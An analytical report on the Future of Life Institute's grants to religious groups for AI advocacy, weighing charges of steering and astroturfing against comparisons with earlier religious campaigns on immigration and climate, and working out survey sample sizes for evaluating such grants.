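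FLI also tells applicants a good deal about whom to oppose. Under the theme of goals, it attributes "the rejection of traditional morality" and "the desire for ultimate power" to Silicon Valley's leaders. The call gave little basis for a proposal to applicants who thought those leaders were mostly decent engineers with a risky product.

FLI could, however, have written much tighter terms if it had wanted only religious support for its own policy. It let each group set its own red lines and urged communities to stand up for their own traditions "rather than caving into pressure". Applicants didn't have to sign the Statement on Superintelligence or back any law, and FLI barred them from using the money to lobby for one.

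Shared vocabulary does not reliably show who influenced whom. In its call, FLI warns that AI could lock in the "technocratic paradigm", and it uses the same phrase in its summary of New Polity's project. Pope Francis made the phrase well known among Catholics in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, so FLI borrowed it from the church. The match therefore does not show that New Polity was repeating its funder's language. "Pro-human" is a better example of FLI's own language. It appears in both the call and the summary of the Indian project, though FLI may have written that summary.

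The best argument that the program steers grantees is that a funder can do so by choosing who gets the money. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes this argument about a different funder, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to cover AI. The center says that its donors have no involvement and that its staff never see a story before publication. The Dossier replies that whoever decides which reporters get money has no need to edit their copy.

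As with any competitive grant, FLI's reviewers could have steered the program by preferring worried applicants to hopeful ones. Nobody outside FLI can check whether they did, because FLI has not published the rejected proposals or the reviewers' scores. None of the sixteen summaries describes a project that would argue for faster AI development, but groups that want faster development had little reason to apply to FLI, so their absence is weak evidence of how the reviewers chose.

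None of the summaries mentions a moratorium, FLI's most distinctive demand, which suggests that the reviewers weren't selecting for it. They seem to have wanted religious groups to take AI seriously, without insisting on a conclusion. FLI's wording and selection probably push grantees toward concern about AI and toward public activity, but there is little published evidence that they push grantees toward a moratorium.

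That judgment rests on short summaries, and a group that hopes for a second year's payment has a reason to stay agreeable.

### What religious bodies said without FLI's money

FLI's religions project began in 2024. Two of the four best-known religious statements on AI came years earlier, and the other two came from the Vatican.

| Date | Statement | Who issued it | Point closest to FLI's concerns |
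|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Evangelical statement of principles on AI | More than 65 evangelical leaders | AI must not take over the dominion that God gave to people |
| February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | The Pontifical Academy for Life, with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government | Someone must always be responsible for what a machine does |
| January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | The Vatican | Putting a human product in God's place is idolatry |
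| May 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Pope Leo XIV | AI is a moral question about dignity, work, war and power |

Prude reported in *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* that the signatories of the 2019 statement included the president of the Southern Baptist Convention and the president of Focus on the Family, a large conservative ministry. They thought AI could enhance work and help Christians spread the gospel. They also wrote that people should not use it to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity. They thus expressed a worry about human control five years before FLI started its work with religions.

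Catholic concern is older still. Popes have written about workers' dignity and concentrated economic power since 1891, and have applied the same teaching to AI. In 2024 Pope Francis asked whether AI would meet humanity's needs or add to the power of "the few technological giants", according to Perrigo. *Antiqua et Nova* says AI might prove more seductive than older idols because, unlike them, it can speak or at least seem to.

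Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Pope Leo, discussed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* with Renée DiResta for Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. The episode's summary describes the encyclical as opposing centralized power rather than technology. FLI also objects to concentrated power, but a Catholic could share that objection and still want AI research to continue at full speed under different owners.

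None of this rules out FLI influence. Max Tegmark spoke at a Vatican forum three months before *Antiqua et Nova* appeared, and he signed the September 2025 appeal to Pope Leo. But the Vatican heard from many others too, and there is no sign that FLI paid for either document. Religious statements made independently of FLI can still involve other outside interests. The Charles Koch Foundation helped pay for the 2019 statement, and two technology companies signed the Rome Call alongside the Vatican's academy.

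Other religious bodies reached similar concerns independently. The G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups together around the meetings of the world's largest economies, dates its discussions of AI to 2022. In its first formal policy paper on AI, from May 2026, it discusses the dangers of generative AI in war and to relationships, spiritual life, religious freedom and the environment. By then the forum's association had endorsed a declaration that FLI helped bring about, so the early discussions are better evidence of independence than the paper. A coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals has urged the House of Representatives to rein in chatbots, according to Chow. The archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, also raised concerns in June 2026, as reported in Christian Today's *Archbishop of Canterbury highlights benefits and risks of AI*.

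FLI acknowledges in the call that religious communities have started "a growing number of initiatives" on AI, and it holds up two religious appeals as models. Believers did not need FLI to tell them what to think about dignity, work, loneliness and the power of large companies.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The finding is more credible because the foundation would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. Religious statements on AI before 2025 had much the same priorities. If a denomination that had never discussed superintelligence used an FLI grant to adopt a red line against it, FLI would deserve much of the credit or blame.

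Even then, the idea might not have come from FLI, because a bishop can now pick up part of FLI's position from the companies it criticizes. *Experts* (Gina Christian, 2026) reported that several AI industry leaders had called for a slowdown by September 2026, and that two Catholic specialists thought those calls worth heeding.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said in Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* that many executive branch staff, especially religious ones, felt increasingly at odds with the administration. His employer probably received an FLI grant in 2025, so his account may not be independent of FLI.

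### How open the funding is

FLI has been open about the program. It advertised the program in a newsletter that it says has more than 70,000 subscribers, and it has published a summary of every project. The call also appeared on a public effective altruism site. Some earlier grantees, such as IST, have been equally open.

Most of the summaries on FLI's page don't name a group, so a member of a church that took the money may be unable to learn of it there. FLI may have good reasons for some of the omissions, such as the safety of a group in Pakistan, but it hasn't given any.

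An astroturf campaign is made to look like a spontaneous citizens' movement while its organizers or funders stay hidden. FLI's program doesn't fit that definition because FLI runs it under its own name. A grantee could still create the same false impression by organizing its members without telling them who was paying. The Gospel Coalition's appeals for donations are a mild example, since they don't mention FLI.

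### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI was less open about a political project it ran. In January 2026, while religious groups were still writing their proposals, roughly 90 political and civic leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans to work on a common statement about AI. Participants told The Verge that Tegmark had invited them. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the attendee list remains private.

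The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Institute for Family Studies. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it too.

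Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, told The Verge that the union "spent a lot of time talking to" Tegmark, FLI's chair, over several months. She found that her union and FLI had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while". Her account gives some support to both sides. Tegmark worked hard to bring her in, but she already had a policy on AI in schools and helped to draft the declaration, though she couldn't go to New Orleans.

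FLI emphasizes the variety of signatories. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was "the only issue" that had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. The list is good evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines, but weaker evidence of support for FLI's full program, because the declaration's priorities include headings such as "Accountability for AI companies", which few people outside the companies would object to.

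A private meeting is normal when political opponents are trying to agree on a text, and many of them would have stayed away from a public meeting. Still, the privacy gave critics something to object to. FLI could have named the attendees who agreed to be identified and said who paid for the event.

### The dispute over Humans First

The Dossier's best-documented accusation of astroturfing is against Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, set up the group without advertising where they worked. According to The Dossier, the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Humans First presented itself as a movement of "everyday people", but The Dossier found that almost all the people on the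 group's early Instagram account worked for organizations aligned with effective altruism.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. It also cites NBC's report that the center "incubated" the group and gave it an initial loan, to be repaid from donations.

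Real people came to the meetings. Spitfire News counted nine town halls in less than a month, starting in the American South. In March, a gathering in a New York church drew engineers from AI companies and neighbors worried about electricity prices, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Half an hour after it began, David Sacks, one of the White House's main AI advisers, wrote on X that Humans First was "a censorship power play".

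A month later the group stopped trying to unite left and right and became an organization of "grassroots conservatives". Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, took charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right worked too differently for the original plan to succeed. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them.

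Jordan Schachtel, The Dossier's publisher, saw the change as a rebranding. Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years. She also said that Humans First had become separate before she joined and had taken no money from him. Her reply did not address the center's loan. The charge of astroturfing has some substance in this case, at least for the group's first months.

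The Dossier offers thin evidence for its claim that Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, co-founded Humans First "in collaboration with the Future of Life Institute". It cites Tegmark's invitations to Allen, first to a private gathering in Manhattan and then to New Orleans. Allen told Transformer that he had discussed creating the group with the heads of the Center for AI Safety, starting in the summer of 2025. The Dossier also calls FLI "EA-funded", although nearly all of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency.

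The accusation of censorship is weaker still. The Dossier argues that safety standards would let institutions without conservative members decide what AI may say. A badly written law could allow this, since an official with the power to approve models could reject one for its political answers. But The Dossier quotes no proposal to restrict speech, and under the proposal in the letter from Kremer's group, Trump's own administration would approve models.

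The Dossier's article makes a concession about Humans First that is also useful for judging the religious grants. It accepts that Bannon and Beck may hold their views on AI sincerely, and that they reached them through "a distinctly conservative and biblical lens". It says the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them."

Most of FLI's religious program is closer to gathering existing support than to recruitment. FLI mostly pays groups that already have their own reasons to worry about AI, and helps them express those worries publicly. Critics can still object, because funding determines which sincere views get heard. But a pastor who has preached against idols for years does not become FLI's recruit by accepting money to preach about AI.

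### Who pays for the attacks on AI safety money

The Dossier's articles belong to a broader campaign against AI safety funders. Sacks has complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reports that he cited a poll as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. In the poll, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so the poll can't show that grants caused the gap.

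The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, put effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years. The Washington Examiner says the total covers left-of-center causes and non-profit grantmaking as well as lobbying, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy. The same report gives a smaller figure of $611 million, which combines gifts to political candidates, to groups that don't disclose their donors, and to AI safety organizations such as FLI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million.

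The AI industry's political money is easier to trace. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors lighter regulation, can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is over 90 times the most FLI planned to spend on its religious grants and about three times its total spending in 2025. NOTUS reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $12.5 million each, as did the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

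Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, whose director, Nathan Leamer, has accused AI safety groups of pushing "doomerism". Build American AI says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar each. Some ads called on Congress to act, and people who clicked may have thought they were asking for stricter rules.

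A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed the campaign after the agency approached her. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts, one mocking "doomers" and the other posing as an extreme doomer. OpenAI says it has not funded or otherwise supported Leading the Future or Build American AI, and that Brockman's donations are personal.

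Advocates of regulation also receive company money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though Anthropic is its only disclosed donor.

None of this connects The Dossier to industry money, and its criticism would need an answer even if there were a connection. The comparison does help in assessing the charge of concealment, because FLI's religious program has a public call and list of projects, which make it much easier to inspect than the influencer campaign.

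### Religious objections to secular money

Some religious writers distrust this kind of funding whatever the subject. First Things' *When Progressive Foundations Fund Evangelism* attacks The After Party, a Bible study on politics that evangelicals launched before the 2024 election. Secular foundations on the left supplied most of its money. Curtis Chang, one of its founders, argued that pastors who used it could have "plausible deniability" if anyone complained. The magazine objects that the course claimed to be nonpartisan while favoring one side.

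Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* argues that apocalyptic beliefs about AI work like a religion, with their own account of existence and of where history is heading. It concludes that lawmakers should treat people who hold these beliefs like any other religious group in public debate, and should be wary of letting one such community write the rules. If that is right, bringing in bishops, rabbis and imams with different priorities makes capture less likely, unless the funder picks only those who agree with it. The argument has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, since a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true.

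The First Things objection is the harder of the two for FLI to answer. FLI says that most clergy know too little about AI. But the less pastors know, the less able they are to notice what a grantee's course leaves out, and the more they depend on whoever wrote it. AI and Faith's courses reduce this danger by letting participants choose their own response. A denomination could reduce it further by asking a theologian and a computer scientist, neither funded by FLI, to read a course before its churches use it.

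## How to tell whether the grants change anything

A grant to a religious group can produce outputs (such as events held or clergy trained), change attitudes (what members believe), and affect policy (what legislators and other officials do). A group can train 200 pastors without changing anyone's mind, or change many minds without affecting the law.

FLI's reporting rules would mostly capture outputs. A grant can be renewed only if the group's reports show "satisfactory progress", which FLI doesn't define. A group that has to show results within a year will naturally report what it can count, such as attendance. FLI would learn about attitudes only if a grantee chose to survey its members, which the grant can pay for. It would learn least about legislation, because grantees can't spend its money on lobbying. The call mentions reports only for renewal, so it is unclear what a group with a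 one-year grant has to report at the end.

### The Evangelical Immigration Table

The Evangelical Immigration Table is one of the closest comparisons. This coalition has campaigned since 2012 for secure borders and a path to legal status for immigrants. Its early members included the National Association of Evangelicals and the ERLC, the Southern Baptist policy agency. In 2013 the coalition ran radio ads featuring pastors and asked congregations to spend 40 days praying over Bible verses about immigration. Two weeks of ads in 14 states cost $400,000, according to Christianity Today's *Radio Ads Continue ‘Largest Ever’ Immigration Reform Effort by Evangelicals* (2013). That is more than four times the average grant in FLI's program.

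Michele Margolis, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the campaign's effect by surveying a national panel of 2,000 adults in February 2013, September 2013 and February 2014. The Christian Post's *Evangelical Ads Changed Attitudes on Immigration, Study Finds* gives her early results. Among white evangelical Republicans, opposition to reform with a path to legal status fell from 62% to 55% and then to 50%, while other Republicans became more opposed. Among white evangelicals, opposition fell from 62% to 47% in the 16 states with ads and stayed at 50% in the other states.

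The comparison between states is weaker than it looks. Evangelicals in the states with ads started out 12 points more opposed and ended up close to everyone else, so some of the fall in opposition may have happened without the ads. White evangelicals are also a minority of any national sample, so the figures probably rest on a few hundred people. The coalition had organizers working with pastors in most of the same states, and their work may explain part of the fall.

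Margolis also ran an experiment with 1,000 people. One group heard a real ad, another heard the ad without its religious language, and a third heard no ad. Born-again Christians and people who read the Bible literally supported reform more if they had heard the religious version. This is better evidence that the religious message itself changed opinions, at least right after people heard it.

The coalition publicized the early figures in a press release, *ICYMI* (Evangelical Immigration Table, 2014), saying that the ads had "moved the needle". But the published article, *How far does social group influence reach?* (Margolis, 2018), found that the change in opinion did not make evangelicals more willing to act politically for reform. The coalition had more success in making opponents less active. That could help a legislator who fears angry phone calls, but the House never passed the reform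 bill that the Senate had approved by 68 votes to 32.

Clergy also seem unlikely to have carried the message. Djupe (2017) describes an early 2014 survey of nearly 400 clergy from five denominations, of whom only 5.5% had heard of the coalition. The figure was no higher in states with ads, and even among the clergy most active on immigration it was 11%. Only about 2% of the clergy invited gave usable answers, and four of the five denominations had no obvious tie to the coalition, so the true figure for evangelical pastors could be quite different. Still, FLI expects religious leaders to influence their members, and this survey is a reason to check whether the leaders have heard the message at all.

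Later research on religious messages has had mixed results. *Jesus was a Refugee* (2024) reports a national experiment in which a message about Christian values made white evangelical Republicans more favorable to refugees on some measures but not others. The effect was stronger among people more committed to their evangelical identity.

Long-term change is harder to find. *How Trump Appeals to Evangelical Americans on Immigration*, from PRRI, which polls Americans on religion and politics, found little change over eight years in how many people see newcomers as a threat. In 2023, 70% of white evangelical Protestants said growing numbers of immigrants threatened American customs and values. A 2025 survey sponsored by the coalition found most evangelicals wanted a path to citizenship. A person may feel threatened by immigration and still support legal status for people already in the country,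 so an organization can make its campaign look like a success or a failure by choosing only one of these questions.

### Pope Francis's climate encyclical

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, which presented climate change as a moral issue. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities had surveyed a national panel that spring and surveyed the same people again in October, according to George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015). Commonweal reports that the panel had 905 people.

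The share of Catholics who were certain that global warming was happening rose from 31% to 44%, according to Religion News Service (2015). About 35% of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views, but most said "a little" and only 6% said "a lot". Catholics are roughly a fifth of American adults, so the Catholic results probably come from about 200 people. The study also had no comparison group known to have missed the pope's message, so his influence is hard to separate from that of other climate news that year.

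Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reached a less hopeful conclusion after surveying national samples with extra Catholics before and after the encyclical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* reports that people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned overall than people who had not. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* reports that knowing of the encyclical was associated with more worry about the climate among liberals and less among conservatives.

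This does not prove that the encyclical divided people, because those with strong political views may have been more likely to hear about it. A related study suggests how it could have divided them. Whether people accepted the message depended on how credible they found the pope, and conservative ideology lowered his credibility (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2017).

Other studies also disagree. *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) used panel data and found that the encyclical influenced Catholics through both its factual claims and its moral argument. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* links hearing the message to some kinds of activism among people already convinced. But in *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, a survey experiment in Italy, attributing the message to the pope did not significantly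 raise nominal Catholics' support for a tax on meat. Very religious people supported the tax slightly less when the message was attributed to him, though the statistical evidence was weak.

A famous religious leader can affect opinion, but political loyalties limit the effect and may reverse it for some people. AI divides Americans less by party than climate change does, which may help FLI's grantees. They should still report results separately for liberals and conservatives, because a ten-point rise in one group and an equal fall in the other could average out to no change.

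### Outside money in two evangelical campaigns

The Evangelical Immigration Table relied on the National Immigration Forum, a secular advocacy group, for logistics. In 2012, the year the coalition began, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Forum a grant to build consensus on immigration among evangelicals and businesses, according to the foundation's list of awards, *National Immigration Forum, Inc*.

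By 2013 some conservative writers were calling the coalition a front for George Soros, the billionaire who funds liberal causes. In The Christian Post's *National Immigration Forum Answers Questions About Soros, Chamber of Commerce Funding*, the Forum's director, Ali Noorani, replied that money from a Soros foundation was about 10% of the Forum's budget and paid only for internal operations.

Samuel Rodriguez, a coalition member who later helped release the 2025 letter to President Trump, had to ask the Forum who was paying. He was told that the donors included the Republican investor Paul Singer, Walmart and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber then denied funding the coalition or its ads. Noorani explained that the Chamber had supported a broader project, of which the coalition was the religious part. If members had known this from the start, they could have answered the accusation much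 faster.

The charge lasted for years. World Relief (2024), an evangelical aid group that helped found the coalition, answered a critical book with a statement that only the Christian member organizations decided the coalition's positions. The ERLC left in September 2025. Religion News Service's *Southern Baptist Convention breaks with the Evangelical Immigration Table* (2025) reports that critics had accused liberal groups of using the coalition to infiltrate churches, and that Trump supporters had tried to close the ERLC partly because it was a member. Miles Mullin, the agency's acting president, told The Christian Post that the coalition work had caused controversy that did not serve Southern Baptist churches well (*ERLC cuts ties with Evangelical Immigration Table, appoints new interim president*, 2025).

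The funding probably made the coalition easier to attack, but Trump's immigration policy had already made its position costly for Southern Baptist leaders.

The Evangelical Climate Initiative had a similar problem from the beginning. It launched in February 2006, when 86 evangelical leaders called for federal limits on carbon dioxide. The Hewlett Foundation's *National Religious Partnership for the Environment* (2006) records a one-year, $475,000 grant for the initiative, awarded less than two weeks before the launch. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund also contributed.

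Two anti-abortion groups attacked the initiative because Hewlett also funded Planned Parenthood. The initiative's spokesman, Jim Jewell, told Baptist Press that the signatories had played no part in accepting the money. He did not know whether anyone had checked Hewlett's other grants first. The dispute had nothing to do with climate change, so a religious group that takes FLI's money should expect questions about what else FLI supports.

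*Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) attributes the initiative's failure mainly to other causes. The organizers had collected prominent signatures without first winning over congregations. When well-known conservatives attacked, few signatories were willing to defend a cause that their own members doubted. Economic conservatives also pressed evangelical leaders to oppose climate laws, which threatened their allies in the energy industry. Over roughly the same years, the share of conservatives who believed that global warming had begun fell from about half to 30%. Many things contributed to that fall, but it shows that the signatures did little to protect the cause.

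Bean and Teles blame the funders for wanting a public statement in time for a legislative campaign. Hewlett money also supported the series in which their analysis appeared, which makes their criticism of funders more credible. Jim Ball, who led the evangelical group behind the initiative, thought it would take three to five years to connect churchgoers to a policy fight. FLI's preference for results within a year carries the same risk. A declaration with many signatures would look good in a first-year report even if few members of the signatories' churches agreed with it.

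### What religious Americans think about AI

The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranks last among the general public's worries about AI, but such findings are only a rough starting point for estimating a religious group's views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that most Americans support government rules for AI. But a person can want rules for chatbots without thinking that AI could cause human extinction, so support for regulation is not a good measure of support for FLI's moratorium.

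Evidence from religious leaders is more specific but covers few people. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology. She told Chow that many were worried about the rush to build AI and felt that religious and other communities were being left behind. Her interviews are useful for learning what troubles leaders, but they can't show how common a view is among ordinary believers.

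Surveys should ask separately about trust in clergy, because members may trust a pastor's advice about a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot but doubt that the pastor knows whether superintelligence would escape human control. The studies of the encyclical suggest that this kind of credibility matters a great deal. Before a grantee trains any clergy, it could ask members how much they trust their own leader on each subject. It could also ask them to rank extinction against job losses, harm to children and other worries, then repeat the questions a year later.

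### How many people an evaluation needs

Suppose a grantee wants to know whether its course for pastors raises support among their members for a red line against superintelligence from 50% to 55%. It draws lots to decide which congregations get the course, then surveys members of both groups. If it could sample individuals independently, it would need about 1,560 people in each group:

7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

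The products in parentheses measure how much answers vary in each group, and 0.05 is the difference the grantee wants to detect. The 7.85 comes from the common standards of an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real and a 5% chance of finding a difference if the course does nothing.

But answers from members of the same congregation are not independent. Members hear the same sermons, often live near each other and may have joined because they already agreed. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between congregations. It ranges from 0, where two members of the same congregation are no more alike than two people from different congregations, to 1, where everyone in a congregation gives the same answer.

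If the grantee surveys 30 people per congregation and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, it has to multiply its sample by 1 + (29 × 0.05), or 2.45. It then needs about 3,800 people from 128 congregations in each group, or almost 7,700 people from 256 congregations across the two groups.

Even if each completed survey cost only $10, one round would cost about $77,000. The average FLI grant is at most about $94,000, so the grantee would have roughly $17,000 left to train pastors in 128 congregations, or $133 per congregation. If the grantee surveyed 60 people per congregation, it would still need 103 congregations per group and would have to survey more people in total, nearly 6,200 per group.

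Larger changes are much easier to detect, as the table shows for the same assumptions.

| Rise to detect | People per group | Congregations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | About 3,800 | 128 |
| 50% to 60% | About 940 | 32 |
| 50% to 65% | About 410 | 14 |

The intraclass correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the real figure for opinions on AI could differ. At 0.01, the five-point test would need 68 congregations per group, and at 0.10 it would need 204.

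FLI could run the five-point test more easily than any single grantee. Nine of its grantees plan some kind of teaching, and they would reach the required total if each recruited about 29 congregations and used the same questions. The result would be an average across very different courses, religions and countries, so it would be better evidence about FLI's program than about any one project.

### What a small grantee could measure instead

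A small group would do better to measure what pastors do after the training. Suppose 40 pastors apply for a course that has room for 20 this spring and 20 next year. The group draws lots for the spring places and, six months later, asks all 40 whether they have taught a session on AI. If 12 of the trained pastors say they have, compared with 3 of those still waiting, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The study takes little more than 40 phone calls. Pastors may exaggerate to please the people who trained them, so the group should also ask for the session's date or a handout from it.

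Knowledge is another practical measure. A course is more likely to produce a 15-point rise in the share of members who can explain what a companion chatbot does than a 15-point change in their views on superintelligence. Detecting that rise would take 14 congregations per study group, which a regional denomination might manage. The religious group should write the questions before the course begins and ask them again some months later, when people have had time to forget.

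Groups that want political results can count the actions their members take. Bean and Teles describe an environmental group in Georgia that taught Southern Baptist volunteers to save energy at home, then gave them the phone number of their local electricity cooperative. Volunteers from five churches called to oppose three planned coal plants, and the developers dropped two of them, partly because of the calls. An FLI grantee could record how many members wrote to an AI company or asked a school board about chatbots. If it hopes to influence a denomination's resolution on AI, it can keep dated drafts and note who proposed each change.

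Whatever else a group measures, it should record complaints, canceled sessions and pastors who drop out. FLI could encourage this by promising not to deny a group second-year funding because of bad news in its first-year report.
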